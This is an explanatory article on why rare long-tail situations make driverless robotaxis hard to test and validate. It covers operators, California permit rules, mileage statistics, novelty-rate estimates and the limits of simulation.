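# Rare situations in autonomous driving and the gap between testing and the road

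## How driverless cars are tested and released, and what the long tail is

A driverless car travels with no human at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving, within stated conditions, without a human watching the road. Companies in the United States and China run paid taxi services with these cars, which the industry calls robotaxis.

Driverless cars handle ordinary traffic well. Many of their notable failures happen in situations that are each rare but together common, which engineers call the long tail. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues and restricts permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure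 on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt there. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles that were trying to slow traffic. A large fleet regularly encounters situations like these, which most drivers rarely see.

### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It operates in 15 US cities. September 2026 was its busiest month in California, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took that count from state regulators' data and also found that nearly half of the miles carried no passenger. Empty miles still matter for safety because an empty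 car can hit someone. They are included in the industry's usual unit, rider-only miles, which counts all miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, whether or not anyone is riding.

China has several large operators. ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) describes Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, as the country's largest. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), citing Baidu's quarterly results, reports that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and had passed 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) of autonomous driving by the end of that month. Presence can mean road tests, as in London and Hong Kong, or paid service, as in Dubai. The distance covers autonomous driving in general, with no separate figure for kilometres without a person at the wheel, so it cannot be compared with a count of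 rider-only miles.

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its connected service area in the southern city of Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres. Another company, WeRide, had over 1,800 vehicles in more than 60 cities across 13 countries at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

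### What the system does

Driving software runs in a loop many times a second. Suppose a cyclist just ahead of a robotaxi is approaching a van parked in the cycle lane.

In each cycle of a driverless car's control loop, cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw readings of the street. Detection software finds objects in those readings, such as a cyclist and a van, and classifies each one. Tracking software links each new sighting to earlier ones to work out the object's position, direction and speed. Prediction software then estimates where everything that can move may go over the next few seconds. It commonly produces several possible paths with a probability for each. The cyclist, for example, may brake behind the van or swing out around it. Planning software uses those paths to choose the car's course and speed, perhaps slowing it down to leave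 a gap, and control software converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state adopted in 2026, divides the driving task in much the same way. It lists detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and controlling the car's sideways and forward motion. It adds signalling and using the horn, but excludes choosing the destination.

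Detection and prediction rely mainly on machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from large sets of recorded examples. Planning has traditionally mixed learned parts with hand-written rules, and control draws more on conventional engineering. Some developers now use end-to-end learning, training one large network to go from sensor readings to driving decisions. Pony AI says it trains its driving model in two steps. Pre-training builds basic skill, and reinforcement learning (repeated trial and error with scored results) then improves the model's decisions in simulated traffic. The company told investors, without giving supporting test results, that only the second step can take a model beyond the limits of human driving data and solve the safety problems of the long tail.

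Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, so a failure to recognize something unfamiliar can carry through to the car's driving decisions. If the detection software misses a person, the prediction software can't estimate that person's path, and the planner chooses a route as if the person weren't there. End-to-end learning removes the hand-offs between stages, but it still depends on what the training examples contained.

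SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, which includes the driver assistance in many private cars, a human must watch the road even while the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis belong to Level 4, where the car needs no such person within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. California counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems.

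### The operational design domain

Engineers call those stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, weather, speeds and times in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the ODD for its paid service in California. It includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and at all hours. It also includes all rain and fog, in which Waymo's cars tend to drive more slowly. The only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the roadway.

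In November 2025 the California DMV extended the permitted area for Waymo's robotaxis from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly in the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Other approved domains have been far smaller. A California DMV list shows that Nuro, a delivery-vehicle company, was approved for two counties, speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, and weather no worse than light rain and light to moderate fog.

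An ODD is the outer limit of a service, and the cars may cover much less. Waymo reserves the right to narrow its operations by time, place or weather, and a regulator can restrict them too, as California did with the freeways. Waymo designs its system to reach a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside its limits. This is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip.

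An operational design domain describes the roads and weather in which a driverless car is meant to operate, but not the rare situations it may meet there, so most of the long tail lies inside the domain. For example, Waymo's statement covers freeways and makes no exception for those with half their lanes coned off.

### From simulation to paid service

Developers generally begin in simulation, where software can run through dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk. According to ChinaTechNews, Baidu says its new simulator, Apollo World, can run up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, about as much as one test car with a person on board covers in three years. This compares only distance, and the usefulness of a simulated kilometre depends on how closely the simulated street matches a real one.

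The next step is closed-course testing, in which staff set up situations on a private track. California requires this kind of testing before a manufacturer may test on public roads. The manufacturer must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that imitate each intended operating domain as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that the vehicles are safe to operate in those domains.

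Testing on public roads begins with a safety driver, a trained person who sits in the vehicle and takes over when needed. Under the California DMV's rules, that person must have held a valid licence for the past three years without causing an injury crash, have no drunk driving conviction in the past ten years, and take a course that includes recovery from hazardous situations. A switch from automated to manual driving during testing is called a disengagement. California published counts of disengagements for years but no longer does. At this stage, a maker of ordinary light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles, driven throughout the intended domain. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 500,000 for trucks and other heavy vehicles.

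Only then may the company apply to test with the driver's seat empty. People elsewhere can still provide remote assistance, which means advising the vehicle or making decisions for it when it requests help, but not steering it directly. For this phase, the rules again require 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The public may ride in test cars, but the company may not accept payment for the ride from passengers or anyone else.

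Paid service requires a third permit, for deployment. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, a light vehicle must first complete at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy vehicle at least a million, 200,000 of them in California. A robotaxi company must also meet the separate rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

These distances are small. Waymo's fleet of 4,000 could cover 100,000 miles if each car drove 25, so the thresholds can expose a system that fails often but can hardly expose one that fails rarely. California puts more weight on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must submit one with their permit applications, and it may describe how their testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". The unknown unsafe scenarios are the long tail, and it is hard to see how a manufacturer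 could show that its testing had covered them. The DMV must be satisfied before deployment that the risk is not unreasonable, but Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

### The long tail and the forms of rarity

The long tail consists of the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a notable share of risk. The name comes from the shape of a graph that plots kinds of situation by how often they occur. A few common kinds form a tall hump, and a very large number of rare kinds trail off to one side. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, imagines someone trying to learn the Powerball prizes from the results of a million tickets. The odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so even a sample that large almost certainly misses the most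 important outcome. A severe crash is also rare per mile and matters far more than the common outcomes.

A situation can be rare in several ways. It may contain a rare object, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations that tell motorists to give way to crossing jet fighters. It may also involve a rare event, such as a spill of oil or sand that makes the road slippery on a dry day.

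A rare situation may also be an unusual combination of ordinary things. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. Any good set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is a pedestrian leaning on it, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes look almost the same. A high-visibility vest or visible roadworks may help the car tell them apart, but the worker may have no vest and the roadworks may be round a corner.

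Combinations also make the tail so long. A hundred ordinary features of a street can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of those groups don't require a driver to do anything special, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

The last form covers things that are common in the world but missing from the training data. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or around construction sites, where people often wear yellow. This is the most hopeful case, because a developer who notices such a gap can record the missing examples.

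Koopman also says that any mistake without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case, the industry's term for a single situation in the long tail. This rule is useful to an engineering team because it stops people from dismissing a failure as a freak event. But it isn't evidence that failures come from rare situations, because it counts every failure without an equipment fault as rare. A car can also fail in a common situation that its developers trained it on at length.

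The benefit of collecting more data depends on the shape of the tail. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare kinds of event make up so much of the probability that new kinds keep turning up however much data is collected. Koopman, an experienced engineer, suspects that driving is like this and thinks that catching enough of the rare events is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it at all, though these are judgements rather than measurements.

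### The deployment gap and its measures

The deployment gap is the difference between how a system performs in development and testing and how it performs in real use. The long tail of rare situations causes much of this gap. Test staff can stage only the situations they have thought of, and test cars encounter only what happens during the miles they drive. Paid service then adds more cities, cars and hours on the road, which can expose the system to situations that testing missed.

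No single method measures the gap between testing and the road. Before release, a company can use the statistics of rare events to calculate how many miles it would need for a given degree of confidence, while simulation, track tests and disengagement counts offer quicker but less direct evidence. After release, investigators can study a single crash in detail, as they did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Recalls provide a list of known faults, since each is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update. Operating limits and calls for remote assistance show where companies and regulators expect trouble. With enough miles, researchers can compare a fleet's crash rate with a human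 benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and can compare the whole record with those of other robots.

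## Why rare situations are hard to measure

To judge how safe a driverless car is, a developer has to estimate how often it will have a known, serious event, such as a fatal crash, and how often it will meet kinds of situation it has never met before. Most miles contain neither, so both estimates take a great deal of driving. But the two rates are calculated differently, and a fleet can drive far enough to estimate its crash rate precisely while its developer still knows little about how many unfamiliar situations it has yet to meet.

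### The miles needed to bound a known rate

Even a dangerous fleet can drive a short distance without killing anyone, so a record without deaths only puts an upper limit on the fleet's death rate. If deaths happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 2.996. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n miles without a death is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million miles without a death are compatible with a rate of up to three deaths per million miles, about 275 times the rate for human drivers.

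Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death at that rate, so R = 1 − 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then R^n. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can claim with confidence C = 1 − R^n that it is at least that safe. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). At 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

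A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Four thousand cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet, would need less than four months on the same assumptions.

However, 275 million miles is enough only for the least demanding version of the test, which allows no deaths and shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to answer harder questions and to assess more common events.

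| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, given no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if the true rate is this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than this, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

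For the middle row, estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive farther to reach that number. The last row is the mileage at which a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. At 5 billion miles, that chance would be only 50%. Larger differences take fewer miles to detect, and by the same formula a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

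Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety against fatal crashes by test-driving before release, and that conclusion has held up. Waymo has now driven more than 270 million rider-only miles, but mostly after it opened its service to the public. A few million to a few hundred million miles, however, can be enough to answer useful questions about crashes and injuries.

The calculation assumes that the human death rate used for comparison is fixed and that the car stays the same. But the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. And strictly speaking, a software update that changes how the car drives restarts the count of miles, unless the developer can argue that the old miles still apply.

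Judging safety by miles driven also ignores whatever else is known about the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objects that nobody would develop such a vehicle without abundant precautions. Analysts should therefore ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher grants that strong claims remain hard to prove. It also relies much more on evidence from development, which is harder for outsiders to check than a count of miles.

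### The rate of meeting something new

A death is one kind of event, but the long tail contains a great many kinds of situation. Suppose one of them turns up at a rate of r per mile. The chance that a fleet has still not met it after n miles is exp(−rn), the same expression as before. It can come as a novelty only if the fleet hasn't met it yet, so its expected contribution to the flow of new situations is r × exp(−rn). Adding up the contributions gives the rate at which the fleet meets new kinds after n miles:

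rate of new kinds = sum over all kinds of r × exp(−rn)

The result depends heavily on how the risk is divided among kinds of situation. If a new fleet meets one unfamiliar situation per million miles, those encounters could all come from ten kinds of situation or be spread across 100,000.

| | Ten kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind | one per 10 million miles | one per 100 billion miles |
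| New kinds at the start | one per million miles | one per million miles |
| Kinds met in 100 million miles | almost certainly all ten, about ten times each | about 100, nearly all of them once |
| New kinds after 100 million miles | one per 22 billion miles | one per 1.001 million miles |

With ten kinds of rare situation, rn is 10 after 100 million miles, and exp(−10) is 0.000045, so almost nothing new remains. With 100,000 kinds, rn is only 0.001 after the same distance, and exp(−0.001) is 0.999, so the fleet has reduced its rate of surprises by just 0.1%. It would have to drive 69 billion miles to halve that rate.

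The rule of three doesn't help here, because after 100 million miles it only caps the rate of any single unmet kind at about three per 100 million miles. In the second world, every unmet kind is thousands of times rarer than that, but there are 99,900 of them. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reaches the same limit using the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set. With a chosen confidence, a collection of motorway recordings of a given size contains every category of scenario above a certain frequency, but any number of rarer categories may be missing.

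Koopman built his heavy-tail argument on a similar pair of cases. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, he compared 100 kinds of unsafe surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, with 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion. He supposed that a test team drove a billion miles in each case, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first team would see each kind of surprise about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second would see only 1% of its kinds, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

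In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that if the tail of rare situations is heavy enough, a company cannot reach acceptable safety just by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. Its cars would also need to detect unexpected situations and stay safe without knowing what they are.

This argument assumes that the real world has a heavy tail, with many kinds of rare situation. Nobody has counted the kinds, and Koopman's slide on the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a shifted power law, a curve whose tail falls away slowly, describes the random variation in both human and automated driving. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because the curve describes how vehicles behave, and drivers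 could vary wildly even if the road didn't have 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation.

The arithmetic also assumes that fixing one kind of rare situation doesn't help with any other, though a car that has learned to stop for a mattress in its lane may well stop for a sofa. The more a system generalises in this way, the fewer effectively separate kinds there are, and the closer its developer comes to the easy case.

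### Telling the two cases apart

Each of the two imaginary fleets would log about 100 encounters in 100 million miles. One log would show the same ten situations repeatedly, while almost every situation in the other would be new.

A developer can measure this difference without knowing how many kinds exist. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new kinds is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. The chance of meeting a given kind exactly once in n miles is rn × exp(−rn). Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, which is n times the rate of new kinds in the formula above, so dividing by n gives that rate. In the heavy-tailed world, about 100 kinds would be seen once in 100 million miles, which gives the correct estimate of about one new kind per million miles. In the other world, the log would almost certainly contain no kind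 seen only once, and the estimate would be zero.

The method has a long history outside driving. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) begins with a related problem from the early 1940s. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

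The counts alone are enough for a good forecast if the return trip is no longer than the original. Forecasts for much longer trips need an assumption about the tail. If it follows a power law, Eriksson recommends dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of kinds seen at all, and using the result as the exponent α. When the total distance grows by some factor, the number of known kinds then grows by that factor raised to the power α. A fleet with 200 kinds in its log, half of them seen once, would have an α of 0.5, and doubling its miles would add about 83 kinds. Corbet noticed that this ratio seemed to stay constant as he collected. A fleet operator who saw the same thing would have reason to worry, because the ratio would fall if the fleet were running out of new situations.

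No test distance chosen in advance can guarantee that a fleet has met enough rare situations. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out that for any fixed amount of testing, some distribution is heavy-tailed enough to leave the chance of a new failure near 1. Any bound on that chance therefore has to depend on the failures observed during testing. A team that checks its estimate every week and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop on a lucky one, so Li, Hays and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks. They tried it on records of AI coding agents. A version for driving would have to account for roads and software that change during the test.

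It is harder still to decide what counts as one kind of situation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines recordings of people wearing motion sensors. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fell into 14 states. Sorting them by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well produced 78 states, and a larger share of them were under-sampled. Under a much finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The same would happen with driving data. "Pedestrian at night" is common, but "pedestrian in a dark coat stepping out from behind a parked lorry at night" may appear once in a log or never. A company can get a reassuring estimate by using broad categories, so the estimate means little unless the company also publishes its categories.

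Measuring rare situations also depends on people noticing new ones. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, much as software teams track the number of bugs found in each week of testing. It warns that this number is useful only if staff investigate near misses and odd but harmless behaviour. A team that ignores these events will record few surprises and conclude that few remain.

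### Why rare events teach so little

The arithmetic so far is optimistic for systems that learn from data, because it is based on the assumption that a developer can make the system handle a situation after encountering it once. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when they appear in the training data, because nearly all the rest of the data contains almost no information about them.

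Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training program adjusts a neural network's parameters. The program estimates the gradient by averaging the adjustments computed from individual examples. Suppose only a small share ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and the adjustments from ordinary examples average out to zero. In a finite batch, the ordinary examples still add noise because their adjustments rarely cancel exactly. Liu and Feng compare this estimate with one that ignores every ordinary example. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times as large. If one example in a million is critical, the developer needs about a million times as much data for the same precision. The proof assumes that adjustments are typically as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones, which Liu and Feng think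 is realistic early in training.

The obvious remedy is to train only on the critical moments, which someone must first identify. Even a recording of a crash is mostly uneventful driving until another driver does something dangerous. The network also needs near misses, so that it learns what worked as well as what failed.

Liu and Feng distinguish the problem of rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations explodes as the number of variables grows. Deep learning has handled the latter well in games such as Go, which has too many positions for any program to enumerate. They attribute the long-tail problem to the two combined, since safety-critical moments are rare and also differ from one another in a huge number of ways. One response is to oversample dangerous situations in simulation, but the many variables on real streets make that harder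 too.

### How rare the recorded situations are

Two developers have published how much of their driving they regard as long-tail. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset of difficult scenes from Waymo's driving logs. They used fixed rules and AI models that can interpret images to search for scenes in categories such as construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. In one test, the search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those miles as not long-tail, leaving 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

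Motional, an American developer of driverless cars, reports a much larger share. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says the company selected 105 hours from 10,000 hours of human driving, or about 1%. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, explain that an AI model scored each clip of front-camera video for difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82% of them.

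Motional's share is more than thirty times Waymo's, but the two companies seem to have used different standards, so the difference is little evidence of whose streets are more unusual. Motional required something unusual to change what the car does, for example by making it brake, give way or change lanes. An aggressive cut-in that forces the car to brake may count, but a strange object on the pavement doesn't. Waymo's reviewers apparently wanted something rarer, since they rejected most of what the search found, including scenes that met the written criteria for their categories.

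The starting material also differed, because Motional's engineers had filtered the logs before the search, so dull driving was probably under-represented. Waymo measured its driving in miles and Motional in hours, which matters because a car stopped for a fallen tree adds time but no distance. The round total of 20,000 clips in Motional's dataset suggests that the company may have stopped at a target, in which case its logs could contain more such clips.

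Both shares are also far above the one surprise per million miles in the worked example, but they count scenes that people find unusual or demanding, and a driving system may handle most of those well. The shares also don't show the shape of the tail, since 0.03% could consist of a few dozen kinds of scene that keep recurring or thousands that appear once each. Distinguishing between the two would require the companies to publish how often each kind appeared, which the Good-Turing estimate also needs.

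### Whether more data will be enough

Optimists think companies should keep collecting driving data. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general learning methods with enough computing power eventually beat systems that experts design by hand. For driving, this means end-to-end learning on as many miles as possible. Li and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this view. They prove that, under fixed conditions and with a countable set of possible outcomes, the chance of meeting an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and approaches zero. Generalisation is a better reason for hope, because a network trained on enough driving data may not need to encounter every rare situation.

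Koopman says the industry has already spent tens of billions of dollars testing the theory that it could capture every edge case. He adds that the aim was only ever to catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated driving technology, accept that more data and larger networks are necessary but think scaling them is far too slow. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they observe that a network's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of data, with a small exponent. If the exponent is 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10^40 times as much data, which is more than any company will ever have, and a similar increase in the size of the network.

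This number is so large almost entirely because of the exponent, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua took from work on language models, not from measurements of driving. With an exponent of 0.3, the same improvement would take about 10^13 times as much data, which is still out of reach, but the difference shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do offer a reason to expect a small exponent in a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026). It analyses a simple network that sees one common kind of scene 90% of the time and many rare kinds otherwise. The common scene has two equally correct responses, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, but each example shows only one, so these examples keep pushing the network back and forth at random. After T training steps, the useful signal from a rare scene with probability p has grown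 in proportion to pT, while the noise has grown with the square root of T. The data needed to learn the scene therefore grows as 1/p², so a scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. The exponent for the whole tail depends on how heavy the tail is. It is exactly 0.1 for one fairly heavy tail and 0.25 for a lighter one. The analysis uses a toy network, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their result doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

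They also object that standard training minimises the average error, which a rare scene hardly affects. Their example is a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing the traffic. A car could fail every time it met that scene and still have an excellent average distance between failures. They want developers to minimise the error on the worst kind of scene instead, averaged over many variations of it so that a single freak image doesn't dominate the result.

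Mobileye has built an AI agent called Meteor to find the worst kinds of rare situations. Meteor examines a driving model's failures and proposes a cause, for instance that the model overlooks people whose head or legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of indexed video with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the driving model on the results. If the model does much worse on these clips than on average, Meteor treats the failure as real and passes the clips on for training. When there isn't enough real footage, it generates artificial video.

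Whether such a search can succeed depends on the same unknown as the rest of the arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe that the tail is huge but that developers can list its contents if they have tools that can name each kind of scene. If so, one name may cover thousands of situations that looked separate, which makes a hard case easier. But Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* says that Meteor does not target "black swan" events, essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions that no developer can realistically train against. These events fill Koopman's heavy tail, and Mobileye has published no estimate of how much of the risk they carry. Koopman also warns that retraining on a known edge case may fail to correct it.

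## What simulation and closed-course tests cover and what they leave out

Developers can create rare situations in software or on a private track instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. They don't have to drive long distances to encounter one, because a simulator can put a pedestrian in front of the car on every run. But engineers have to specify each situation or use a traffic model that generates it, so the tests leave out any situation that neither the engineers nor the model produced.

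### Replaying recorded drives

The most direct method starts from the log of a real drive, which contains a map and the movements of everything the sensors tracked. The tester has new software drive the same street in simulation in place of the original driver, and the simulator scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

A replay becomes less realistic once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because the other road users keep following theirs. A driver who braked for the original car won't brake for a simulated one that arrives two seconds later, so the replay may show a crash that a real driver would have avoided. It can also hide a crash, because a driver who gave way in the recording will give way again, however aggressively the new software drives.

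A planner's collision rate in simulation can depend on how the other vehicles are simulated. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities into simulated scenes. They ran planning software through 2,201 of them, once with the other vehicles fixed to their recorded paths and once with vehicles that could slow down for the car ahead. One learned planner had a collision rate of 51.8% with fixed traffic and 39.1% with reacting traffic. The planner and the streets were the same, so the choice of traffic accounted for about a quarter of the collisions seen with fixed traffic.

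Replay is also limited to the places where the recordings were made, and the main public fleet datasets each cover between one and six cities. Dashcams reach many more places, but video from a single camera doesn't determine the scale of a scene, so Ghosh and colleagues matched the frames to Google Street View panoramas with known positions. They then checked each reconstruction by scoring a replay of the human driver's own route. None of these drivers had caused an incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 of 4,244 scenes scored above 90 out of 100, though the scoring is strict and some of the others may be usable.

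Every planner did badly in the roadworks, even with perfect information about the objects around it. The best one, which combined a learned planner with hand-written safety rules, scored about 60. The planners often failed to change lanes where the temporary layout required it. These were research planners trained on ordinary driving, but Waymo's robotaxis also had trouble with lane closures on Highway 101.

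### Scripted scenarios and reacting traffic

Engineers can also write a scenario by hand, such as a two-lane street at dusk, a car travelling at 30 mph and a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The simulator runs the scenario with many different values for the child's speed and distance and records which ones end in a collision. Developers can repeat the same test on each new version of the software, so scripted scenarios are good for finding what an update has broken.

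Scenario tests in simulation and on closed courses cover only the situations someone thought to write, and their results don't give a crash rate. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed set of scenarios doesn't reflect how often each one occurs on real roads. A car that passes 99% of a company's scenarios could therefore be very safe or very dangerous.

Estimating a rate requires continuous traffic in realistic proportions. TeraSim, an open-source simulator developed mainly at the University of Michigan, builds its traffic from recordings of real roads. Its simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to the test car and to one another. The developers add dangerous acts, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a vehicle may fail to brake when it comes within 20 metres of another that is moving at least 5 metres per second slower.

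In one test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, a simulated vehicle cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. It then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Nobody had scripted this sequence, but the developers had built in both kinds of danger, the cut-in and the rear-end collision. The simulator found a new way to combine them, which is useful because unusual combinations of ordinary things make up much of the long tail. The simulator couldn't have produced a worker turning a hand-held stop sign unless someone had first put such workers into the model.

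### Generated sensor data and world models

Many traffic simulators give the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects, so they don't test the detection software. Testing detection requires a simulator that produces the data cameras and lidar would record. One approach is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the images break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the original sensors never captured parts of the new view.

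A world model, a large neural network that generates a scene moment by moment in response to what the simulated car does, can fill gaps in a simulation. Waymo adapted its version from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control it with driving actions, a layout of roads and road users, or a written description. It can also estimate from an ordinary dashcam video what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a truck blocking the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

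World models can simulate a wider range of situations than any other method, but they are also the hardest to check. A generated elephant can look convincing even if the lidar readings are wrong or it doesn't move as a real one would. Waymo gives no figures comparing how its software behaves in generated scenes and in the same scenes on the road, and it acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in long simulations. Sun and colleagues, who wrote before Waymo's model appeared, found that world models often get the behaviour of road users and the physics of vehicles wrong, and that the errors grow as a simulation runs on. Someone also still has to think of a rare situation and ask the model to generate it.

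Developers also train planners on simulated scenes, and the results give some indication of how well those scenes match the road. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) used an open-source simulator with game-engine graphics to create 13 kinds of dangerous event, including jaywalking pedestrians and sudden cut-ins. Mixing these scenes into real training data reduced a conventional end-to-end planner's error on difficult real scenes by only about 1%, a result the researchers attribute to differences between simulated and real scenes. A planner built on a large language-and-vision model did much better once its inputs included the camera settings and a label for simulated or real data, and the full system improved on difficult scenes by almost half.

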